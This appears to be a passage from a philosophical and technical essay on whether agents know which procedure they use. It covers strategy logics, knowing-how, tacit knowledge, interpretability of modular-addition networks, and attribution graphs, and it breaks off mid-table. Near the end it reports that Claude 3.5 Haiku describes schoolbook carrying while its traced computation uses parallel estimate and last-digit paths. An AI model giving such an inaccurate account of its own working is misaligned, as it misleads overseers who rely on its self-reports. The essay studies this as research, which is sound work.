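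The denial needs an assumption that Belardinelli's definitions leave out. He lets a strategy depend on the complete state of the game, including A's hidden number. "Choose the number that A didn't choose" is then a single strategy that wins in both of the states B can't tell apart, so the formula he wanted to be false is true. Like "the winning card", this strategy describes the right choice without helping B to make it. Ruling it out requires restricting strategies to uniform ones, which prescribe the same action in any two states the agent can't tell apart. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) notes that the original ATEL also ignored whether agents could carry out their strategies given what they knew. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) builds uniformity into the meaning of its formulas.

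Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, proposed a separate operator for the kind of knowledge that B lacks, which they call "practical" or "constructive". They evaluate formulas at sets of states instead of single states. B's set contains the state in which A chose 0 and the state in which A chose 1. For B to have constructive knowledge, a single uniform strategy would have to win from both states, and none does. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a wartime example in which the British, after receiving an intelligence report, have a strategy for saving a convoy and know that they have one, but don't know what it is.

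In all these cases, the agent doesn't know which strategy would work. None of them concerns whether it knows which strategy it is following, and most of these logics can't express that question, because a strategy determines how the game goes but the description of the game at any moment doesn't record it.

### An agent that doesn't know its own strategy

In Huang and van der Meyden's *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014), a global state consists of a state of the environment, along with a local state and a strategy for each agent. An agent's local state is what it currently observes, and K_i φ is true if φ holds at every point where i would have the same local state. Each agent keeps its strategy for the whole run.

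They write σ(j) for the part of the global state that contains agent j's strategy, and e_σ(j)(x) for "j's strategy is the same here as in global state x". The claim that agent i knows which strategy j is using then becomes:

∃x(e_σ(j)(x) ∧ K_i e_σ(j)(x))

In words, there is a global state x in which j has its present strategy, and j has that same strategy in every state that i considers possible. This is the strategic counterpart of Hintikka's conclusiveness condition.

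Huang and van der Meyden's main example of why this kind of knowledge matters comes from computer security. A program encrypts a secret bit with a key bit and sends the result over a line that an attacker can read. Normally it sends the secret unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1. But the program could also follow a strategy that cancels the effect of the key and always sends the secret unchanged, for instance because the attacker has planted a virus. An attacker who knows that the program follows this strategy can read the secret off the line, while one who doesn't know which strategy it follows may see the same bit and learn nothing about the secret.

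The agents i and j may be the same. The formula then means that i knows which strategy it is using, and the formula can be false. Suppose a screen shows an agent the number 2 or 3, and the agent types an answer, which appears next to the number. The agent either always adds 2 to the number or always doubles it.

| Strategy | Number shown | Local state before answering | Local state after answering |
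|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 2 | 2, blank | 2, 4 |
| Double | 2 | 2, blank | 2, 4 |
| Add 2 | 3 | 3, blank | 3, 5 |
| Double | 3 | 3, blank | 3, 6 |

Suppose the agent doubles and the screen shows 3. Before it answers, its local state is "3, blank", and it would be the same if the agent added 2. If x is a global state in which the agent doubles, K_i e_σ(i)(x) is false because the agent can't rule out that it adds 2. If x is a global state in which it adds 2, K_i e_σ(i)(x) is false because e_σ(i)(x) is false. So no x makes K_i e_σ(i)(x) true, and the agent doesn't know its strategy. After it answers, its local state is "3, 6", which occurs only if it doubles, so the formula becomes true. If the screen shows 2, the formula is false both before and after the agent answers. The agent follows its strategy correctly in all four cases.

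A strategy here is again a function, so "multiply by 2" and "add the number to itself" would count as one strategy. But the modeller can separate procedures by treating their intermediate steps as actions. For example, an agent might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 on a scratchpad, then erase everything but the answer. It could write the running totals 1, 3, 6 and so on, or it could write 10,100 and halve it. Both strategies end in 5,050, but they are different because their steps differ. While the agent is calculating, its scratchpad shows which strategy it is using. Once only the answer is left, its local state is the same either way, and it no longer knows how it got there. This is because Huang and van der Meyden's agents remember only what is in their current observation, whereas an agent with perfect memory would still know which strategy it had used.

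This semantics also includes a second knowledge operator, D_{i,σ(i)}, which covers everything that follows from agent i's local state together with i's strategy. When the screen shows 3 and the agent hasn't answered yet, the agent doesn't know in the ordinary sense that its next answer will be 6, but D_{i,σ(i)} applied to "the next answer is 6" is true. If we replace K_i with D_{i,σ(i)} in the formula for knowing one's own strategy, the formula becomes true in every model, because the strategy is now part of the information. Huang and van der Meyden describe this operator as capturing what an agent knows when it takes its own strategy into account. The modeller has to decide whether a given agent does so.

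Game theorists usually assume that players know their own strategies. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) includes the standard result that a player who chooses a strategy knows that they choose it. In an example from *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, a forgetful player can't see which of two positions they have reached, but can infer it because they know which strategy they are using.

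More recent work has relaxed only the assumptions about what agents know of other players' strategies. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) presents a logic in which a modeller can specify who knows whose strategy, who knows that they know it, and so on without limit. An agent that hasn't learned another's strategy may not even know that it hasn't. But each agent still knows its own strategy by definition.

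This idealization is sensible for a chess player who considers several plans and settles on one, but much less so for a language model, because training fixed its weights without the model choosing among alternatives. One could still apply Huang and van der Meyden's semantics to such a model by treating the procedure that the weights implement as its strategy and the information in its activations as its local state. It is then an empirical question whether the activations carry any information about the procedure. Each agent in the semantics also has a single local state, which determines what it knows and, if its strategy is uniform, what it acts on. A network may not fit this description, because one part may use an intermediate result that never reaches the part that produces the self-report.

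### Knowing how as having a plan

People often credit someone with knowing how to do a thing because they can do it reliably. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, tried to capture this idea while avoiding two problems. A pianist with a broken arm can't play at the moment, but still knows how to. Someone who happens to buy the winning lottery ticket was able to win, but didn't know how to, because they couldn't have guaranteed it. Wang therefore introduced an operator with an explicit precondition. Kh(ψ,φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ, and it is true under this condition:

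There is a sequence of actions that the agent can always complete from every state where ψ holds, and that always leads to a state where φ holds.

The states and actions form a map of the agent's abilities as the agent understands them. In one of Wang's examples, you know that you are at one of several marked places on a floor, but not which one. You know how to reach safety, because going right and then up works from all of them, whereas going straight up works only from some. In another, a patient's symptom has two possible causes, and the treatment for one may be deadly if the patient has the other. A doctor could cure the patient if she knew the cause, but she doesn't know how to do so given only the symptom, because no treatment works for both causes.

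Under one of Wang's axioms, if you know how to get from p to r and from r to q, you know how to get from p to q. Under another, if p already guarantees q, you know how to achieve q given p, because doing nothing is enough. Wang admits, however, that few people would say they know how to digest. He also mentions a new kind of logical omniscience, in which the agent knows how to do whatever its abilities allow. Anyone who understands what each turn does to a Rubik's cube would know how to solve it from any given position, because some sequence of turns solves it.

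Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*, object that a good plan may be available to an agent who can't tell it from a bad one. They describe a baker who can mix ingredients in nine ways, from beating to whipping, but doesn't realize that these sometimes give different results. Some of her cakes turn out well, but she doesn't know how to bake a cake. In their semantics, plans that the agent can't tell apart form a group, and she knows how to achieve something only if every plan in some group achieves it. Both axioms above then fail. The baker might know how to do each half of a job without having worked out how to put the halves together.

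This is an improvement, but it still allows someone to know how to do something without knowing which procedure they are using. Suppose that beating and whipping both produce a perfect cake and that the baker can't tell them apart. Every plan in the group works, so she knows how to bake the cake, but she doesn't know which method she is using.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How*, use "knowing how" to mean knowing how a statement is true. Inquisitive logic treats statements and questions in one system, where "α or β" can raise the question of which it is. Resolving the question means settling on one particular way in which the formula is true. On their interpretation, Kh(α∨β), knowing how "α or β" is true, is therefore equivalent to Khα ∨ Khβ, while K(α∨β), knowing that it is true, is not equivalent to Kα ∨ Kβ. For example, Dora knows that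 Ben or Carla has the key, but she doesn't know how this is true, because she doesn't know which of them has it. In the early days of intuitionism, Heyting explained assertion in similar terms, reading the assertion of p as "It is known how to prove p".

If α is "the calculator keeps a running total" and β is "the calculator uses the formula", this operator expresses what the user wants to know. But the user has to supply the alternatives. Inquisitive logic assumes that a basic statement can be true in only one way, so anyone who knows that it is true also knows how. If we write "the calculator adds correctly" as a single letter p, then knowing p is the same as knowing how p is true, and we can no longer ask about the method.

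### The way one rides a bicycle

In a 2001 paper with Timothy Williamson, Stanley defended his view that know-how is knowledge of facts. According to them, "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" means that there is a way w such that Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, or ∃wK(w is a way for Hannah to ride). The order matters again, because a child who has never touched a bicycle may know that there is some way for her to ride one, which is only K∃w. Wang's truth condition has a similar form but no explicit "knows that", so one can accept his logic without agreeing with Stanley and Williamson.

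Ryle had given reasons to doubt that people need such knowledge. He described a wit who makes good jokes and recognizes bad ones but can't state a recipe for them, even to himself. He also argued that if acting intelligently required first considering a fact, then considering that fact would itself be an act one could perform intelligently or stupidly, so it would require first considering another fact, and so on forever. Stanley and Williamson reply that people use knowledge without considering it. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob knows that this is how to open it, but doesn't usually stop to think about it.

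The wit is a harder case, because he seems unable to identify his way of making jokes at all. The opposite problem also arises, since someone can identify a way of doing something and still be unable to do it. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle, and someone points at a cyclist and truly tells her, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." She now knows of a certain way that it is a way for her to ride, but she still can't ride.

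Stanley and Williamson reply that one can think of the same way under different modes of presentation. Their example is a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire. He has the right man in mind, but he won't reach for water until he thinks of that man as himself. Likewise, Hannah must know the way under a practical mode of presentation, and pointing at a cyclist doesn't give her one. The wit does think of his way of joking under a practical mode, so he knows it even though he can't put it into words. In Aloni's terms, performing and describing would be two ways of identifying the same thing.

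John Koethe objected that this reply assumes what it was supposed to explain. Stanley and Williamson say little about what a practical mode of presentation is, except that having one goes with complex dispositions to act. If thinking of a way to do something under a practical mode of presentation just means knowing how to do it that way, their definition of know-how is circular.

Even if the reply succeeds, it separates know-how from the ability to describe correctly what one does. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean to the left. Wilbur Wright asked dozens of riders how they turned left. He reported that none got all the facts right when first asked, and that nearly all said they turned the handlebars to the left.

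## Why behaviour does not settle which procedure is used

Listeners cannot tell from a sentence alone which procedure the speaker used, because more than one could have produced it. An observer can check how a cyclist turns left by watching the front wheel, but nobody can watch a speaker put a sentence together. Philosophers and linguists were arguing about what else could count as evidence long before anyone examined the inner workings of a trained neural network, and researchers who study such networks now face much the same problem.

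### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one that leans on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. They are extensionally equivalent, meaning that the same strings of words count as English sentences under both. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, the boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

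For Quine, a rule fits behaviour that it correctly describes and guides behaviour that it helps to cause. Both grammars fit the way all the boys speak, but each guides only half of them. Quine added that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers of English can't normally state either grammar, so neither guides their speech, though both fit it.

This definition combines two conditions that don't always occur together. Years after leaving school, a Danish boy may still be able to recite Jespersen's rules but speak out of habit, so that the rules no longer cause what he says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares such knowledge to training wheels, which a child needs only while learning to ride. Another boy may have forgotten the rules, but the habits he formed by practising them still produce his sentences.

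Noam Chomsky and his followers in linguistics believed in something between fitting a rule and being guided by it. They held that native speakers have a grammar implicitly in mind even though they can't state it. On this view, one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong, because speakers use only one. Quine agreed that speakers must have some systematic habit of building sentences, since they didn't learn each sentence separately. But he found no account of what evidence would show which grammar the habit follows. For example, one grammar might divide "Dora needs keys" into "Dora" and "needs keys", while an equivalent one might divide it into "Dora needs" and "keys".

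Quine thought it was circular to ask native speakers which grouping is the real one. The linguist wants a test because it is unclear what "the real grouping" means, and this test puts the same unclear question to somebody else. Even if everyone gave the same answer, it would be hard to interpret. Quine compared the case to experiments in which the psychologist Smith Stevens asked people whether one sound was twice as loud as another. Their answers followed a regular pattern, but Quine couldn't tell whether the people shared an experience, a way of using the phrase "twice as loud", or a tendency to misjudge physical volume. If a thousand copies of a chatbot describe their arithmetic in the same words, their agreement is just as hard to interpret.

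Thomas Nagel suggested in 1969 that people tacitly know a rule if they recognize it "from the inside" as soon as someone formulates it for them. But a boy who learned from the Latin-style grammar might well feel that Jespersen's rules are right too, because they fit everything he says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Jerry Fodor's argument that if the best simulation of what a person does runs through certain steps, the person tacitly knows those steps, because like effects have like causes. This argument fails for the Danish boys because one machine could simulate them with the first grammar and another with the second, and Fodor's principle would then give two incompatible answers.

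Quine did allow that claims about implicit guidance could make sense if they were linked to other things speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some inferences and rejecting others.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans worked out a proposal of this kind in 1981, using a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes a hundred sentences. For example, the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

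Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. One theory of this language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the twenty words and one for combining them, which says that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property the predicate expresses. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker's use of the sentences cannot show which theory is right about that speaker. Evans looked instead at how speakers learn and lose the language, and Martin Davies later added how they revise it.

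| | One axiom per sentence | One axiom per word |
|---|---|---|
| Number of axioms | 100 | 21 |
| Learning | The learner has to meet all 100 sentences | Ten sentences that include every word can be enough |
| Loss | A single sentence can disappear | A forgotten name takes ten sentences with it |
| Revision when *a* comes to name Harry | Ten separate changes | One change |

Evans meant that the two theories differ about what is inside the speaker. If the theory with one axiom per word is correct, the speaker has twenty internal states, one for each word. A state for a name and a state for a predicate together explain the speaker's reaction to one sentence, and each state helps explain ten such reactions. If the list is correct, the speaker has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. Evans thought that a finished neuroscience would show which theory is correct, and that until then,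 the way speakers gain and lose understanding could provide strong evidence.

Evans held that tacit knowledge of word meanings is not belief, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from the children or serve it to an enemy. A rat that has learned to avoid the same food can use what it has learned only to avoid it. Evans thought that tacit knowledge resembles the rat's state, and described it as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". If he was right, speakers can't use this knowledge to explain how they understand a sentence, even though it causes their understanding.

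Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, accepted that data about learning and loss would be significant but doubted that they supported Evans's conclusion. One could keep the list of a hundred sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding all ten that contain *a*. That would explain the same data without assuming that anyone knows what *a* refers to. This is a serious objection to the claim that speakers know axioms about meaning, but a much weaker one to the claim that they process sentences word by word, because the list with Wright's addition implies that they do.

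Wright also noticed that Evans had twenty states for twenty-one axioms. Evans defined the state for a name as a disposition to judge sentences correctly given an understanding of the predicates, and the state for a predicate as a disposition to do so given an understanding of the names. Wright found these definitions uncomfortably circular. They also imply that a speaker with all twenty dispositions already combines names and predicates correctly. Nothing in the speaker corresponds to the twenty-first axiom, the one for combining words, even though the theory yields no sentence meanings without it.

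Davies replied on Evans's behalf in 1987. A blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), describes his reply, which involves a third theory with only twenty axioms because each predicate's axiom includes instructions for combining it with a name. Davies argued that patterns of revision can separate this theory from the one with twenty-one axioms, which has a separate rule for combining words. Suppose people start using these sentences to talk about yesterday, so that *Fa* comes to mean that John was bald yesterday. A speaker with the separate rule has to change only that rule, but a speaker with the rule built into every predicate has to change ten axioms.

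Patterns of loss can mislead, which gave Davies another reason to look at revision. He imagined a speaker who has memorized all hundred sentences and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. When the supply fails, the speaker forgets groups of sentences that share a word, as if they had lost their knowledge of that word. But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells contain. If *a* came to name Harry, this speaker would have to correct ten cells one at a time.

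The blog post's objection is that somebody could invent a similar story about revision, in which a mechanism changes ten cells together for reasons unrelated to their contents. That may be so, and no finite set of tests will exclude every possible mechanism. But Davies's speaker passes the test of loss and fails the test of revision, so adding a test does eliminate candidates that earlier tests let through.

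Taking homing pigeons as his example, Wright preferred to ask first what program would get a bird home from what it can sense, and only then whether real pigeons embody that program. The states in the pigeon's brain need not match the program's steps one to one. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argued that Wright's proposal presupposes the account given by Evans and Davies. It might, because two programs could send a pigeon along the same route, and finding out which one the bird embodies requires comparing their structure with the causes at work in its brain.

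Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense. A network represents "coffee" by a slightly different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no common element for a shared cause to respond to. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replied that the patterns in a language model only need to be close to each other. Budding cited as evidence an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues found where a model stores facts and edited them. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also responds that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had memorized each sentence about the tower separately, changing one would not have changed the others.

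Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Evans wanted this kind of evidence, which is much easier to get from a network than from a brain. It shows that many outputs have a common cause, but reveals little about the steps by which that cause produces them.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have worked out the steps that some neural networks use to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. They found two different algorithms in networks that answered every question correctly.

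Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The number *t* goes to the point (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number that emerges in training. An ordinary clock face has 12 numbers and *k* = 1.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the two angles:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the angle *w*(*a*+*b*). The horizontal coordinate, for instance, is cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, which equals cos *w*(*a*+*b*).
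3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum, and choose the answer with the highest score.

The pizza algorithm never multiplies the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Find the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre.
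3. Work out which line the midpoint is on. The network does this with absolute values, using the fact that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Each answer *c* gets a score of about |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), and the highest score wins.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies towards half past twelve, and the midpoint between 9 and 4 lies in the opposite direction. Both are on the line for the answer 1. These lines cut the face into slices, which give the method its name. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites are still a problem, so the networks use several circles with different values of *k* and add up the scores.

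Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. One was an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The other was the same except that they held its attention constant. Attention is the mechanism that weighs information from different parts of the input. It can multiply numbers, which the clock algorithm needs to do, so they expected the second network to use a different algorithm.

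The pizza score has an extra factor that depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, so a network that uses this algorithm should be less confident about some pairs than others. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention, whose confidence therefore depended mainly on the difference. The two algorithms thus compute the same function only if the output is taken to be the chosen number without the scores.

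Other tests required access to the networks' internals. Zhong and colleagues calculated how a score responds to a slight change in the representation of each number. The two responses should match under the pizza algorithm, which averages the representations, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies them, so each response depends on the other number. The similarity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the ordinary one. When they removed everything except a single circle from the fixed-attention network's representation of the numbers, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as expected under the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

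So two networks trained on the same sums can behave alike but use different procedures. Quine pointed out that if every alternative to the simplest grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could just choose the simplest and would have nothing left to decide. That condition does not hold for these networks, because the pizza algorithm is not much more complicated than the clock. A modest change to the network was enough to produce it.

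A network may also use both procedures, or some other method. When Zhong and colleagues gradually turned up the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock quite abruptly, but they think some networks in between use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The numbers formed circles in only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods these networks use for later study.

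### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. The paper starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave the remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave the remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

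According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a group of neighbouring answers on one of the circles, including the correct one. Since the circles arrange the numbers differently, the groups overlap very little, and adding up the neurons' contributions gives the correct answer the highest score. They proved that the number of different circles needed for the correct answer to win by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of how many numbers there are. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks of a simpler type, with up to four layers.

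They accept that clock and pizza circuits compute their features very differently, but compare this to two ways of writing breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a network of connections by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving on to more distant points. One programmer may use a linked list and another a queue, but both have written breadth-first search. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied all the neurons that belong to one representation as a single shape, compared hundreds of circuits, and concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention use equivalent representations to carry out the same algorithm.

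This is partly a factual dispute about what shape the representations have. But the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined reacted differently when the researchers changed the inputs slightly or removed circles, and that difference remains even if we call the algorithms the same. You need to know whether a network is a clock or a pizza to predict which pairs it will get wrong when damaged, but not to predict how many circles it will need for larger numbers.

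### How many explanations fit one network

Zhong and colleagues tested two candidate formulas against a network and found that one fitted much better. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass if they tested every candidate. To make this feasible, they used small networks trained to compute simple functions of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Their main example was XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one input is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

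Interpretability researchers have two main ways of finding such a procedure in a network. Some look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs on its own, and then try to work out what its neurons do. Others start with a candidate procedure and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replace the activations that supposedly stand for one value with activations that supposedly stand for another, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that procedure.

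Méloux and colleagues tried both on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each:

- Starting with circuits, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. Each had on average about 536 interpretations in which every neuron acts as a consistent logical operation, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.
- Starting with procedures, they counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could carry out, and tested two. They found 159 ways of matching these two formulas to neurons that passed every replacement test, and both formulas had perfect matches.

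Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals exaggerate the problem for anyone who only wants to know which procedure a network uses. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, because the causal path through the network differs. But two different formulas can also both pass all the tests in one network, which is more troubling. A replacement test is the kind of intervention Budding used to distinguish a shared cause from memorized pairs, and here it fails to distinguish two procedures.

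XOR may be an unusually hard case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways for two explanations to disagree. In line with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, though only up to about four functions. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

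One response is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues reject this because an explanation with one extra neuron is not obviously wrong, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They are more hopeful about stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Another response is to accept several explanations, as long as each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for an engineer, but it makes it difficult to mark a self-report as wrong, because a model that gives either of two incompatible but equally acceptable descriptions has to be counted as correct.

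*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a finding that a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses one compact addition circuit for ordinary sums and for calculations with months and days of the week. A circuit used this widely gives reason to expect correct answers to new questions, but only while it controls the output. The same condition matters when explaining an answer, because a circuit that could have produced it may not be the one that did.

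### When two procedures count as one

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The highest covers what the system computes and why, the middle covers how it represents its inputs and what algorithm turns them into outputs, and the lowest covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register and a child adding on paper may use the same algorithm with very different parts. Questions about procedures normally belong to the middle level. For networks that do modular addition, however, the middle level itself includes more and less abstract descriptions. The approximate remainder theorem is a more abstract description than the clock and the pizza.

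Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in 2009 that there is no single correct rule for when two programs are the same algorithm. Such a rule would have to be transitive, meaning that if the first program is the same algorithm as the second, and the second the same as the third, then the first is the same as the third. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary judgments about sameness. Suppose someone adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in order. She could instead add them in pairs from the outside in, starting with 1 + 100 and 2 + 99. Since each pair makes 101, she could write down 101 fifty times and add those up. Then she could multiply 101 by 50, and finally write 50 as half of 100, which gives the familiar formula *n*(*n*+1)/2. Each change is small enough that many people would say she was still using the same method, yet by the end she no longer keeps a running total of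 the numbers.

The parts researchers use to build their explanations are vague in the same way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out that when researchers speak of "the" feature for a medical condition in a language model, they are often grouping several internal representations that differ slightly in content but play roughly the same role. Whether to group them depends on the purpose of the explanation.

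Questions about procedures can still be answered, but the asker has to specify which alternatives the answer should rule out. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what month comes six months after August. It says February and explains that it counted forward month by month. It might instead have added 6 to 8 and subtracted 12, or recalled the answer from a text it had seen in training. All three procedures give February, so to score the explanation, an experimenter needs to find something else on which they differ. Counting passes through September and October, addition passes through 14, and recall needs none of these. The experimenter can then look for these intermediate values in the activations and run replacement tests on them.

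The experimenter also has to decide which questions the explanation should cover, because a model might recall the answer for common cases and calculate the rest. They also need a way to score an explanation when the model uses two procedures at once, as some of the networks between clock and pizza may. The experimenter should make these decisions before reading the model's explanation. "I worked it out from the number of the month" is true of many procedures, and an experimenter who chooses the level of description afterwards can nearly always find one at which the explanation is correct.

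## Comparing a model's account with its traced mechanism

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a comparison of a model's explanation with the computation behind its answer. They had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a different method.

### Attribution graphs

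Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons but not its attention. These layers process the information at each token. The transcoder is trained to reproduce their output with as few active units, called features, as possible, and many of the resulting features represent something recognizable. The version for Haiku had up to 30 million features.

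Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. For addition, they could be more thorough by giving the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated each feature. A feature for totals of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for particular last digits as a grid.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features contributed to one particular output. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

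A = a × w,

where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt. The arrows into t add up to its total input, so one can read off which earlier features made it active. This works only because the researchers record the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. It also has error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts, and researchers group similar features by hand.

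The graph describes the imitation, and the original model might work differently, so the researchers test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also contains the exchange about 36 and 59, first demonstrated this with a geography question. Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph has features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring such effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

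### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5.

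Together, the two results single out 95. For example, if the estimate narrows the total to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision, which helps sharpen the estimate.

The features for combinations such as "6 and 9" work like entries in a table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs them because it can't get from the two numbers to their total in one step. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a feature received separate inputs from the two numbers and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs in different pairs, so the feature would also be active for at least one of them, although neither makes 5.

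The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the features for a total near 92 stayed mostly active, and the model answered 98, the nearby number one would get if both last digits were 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

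We can't tell from 98 or 91 whether Haiku carries. A child who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 by the schoolbook method, because 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does. The better evidence is that Haiku still estimated a total in the nineties when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. The schoolbook method needs the carry from the ones to reach the nineties, since 3 + 5 is only 8. A more direct test would replace the features for "6 and 9" with features for "1 and 1". The schoolbook method would then give 82, because there is no carry, whereas combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 2 would give 92.

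### The schoolbook answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", and gave the last step as 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

| Step in the explanation | Counterpart in the traced computation |
|---|---|
| Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | A feature for "6 and 9" leads to "ends in 5" |
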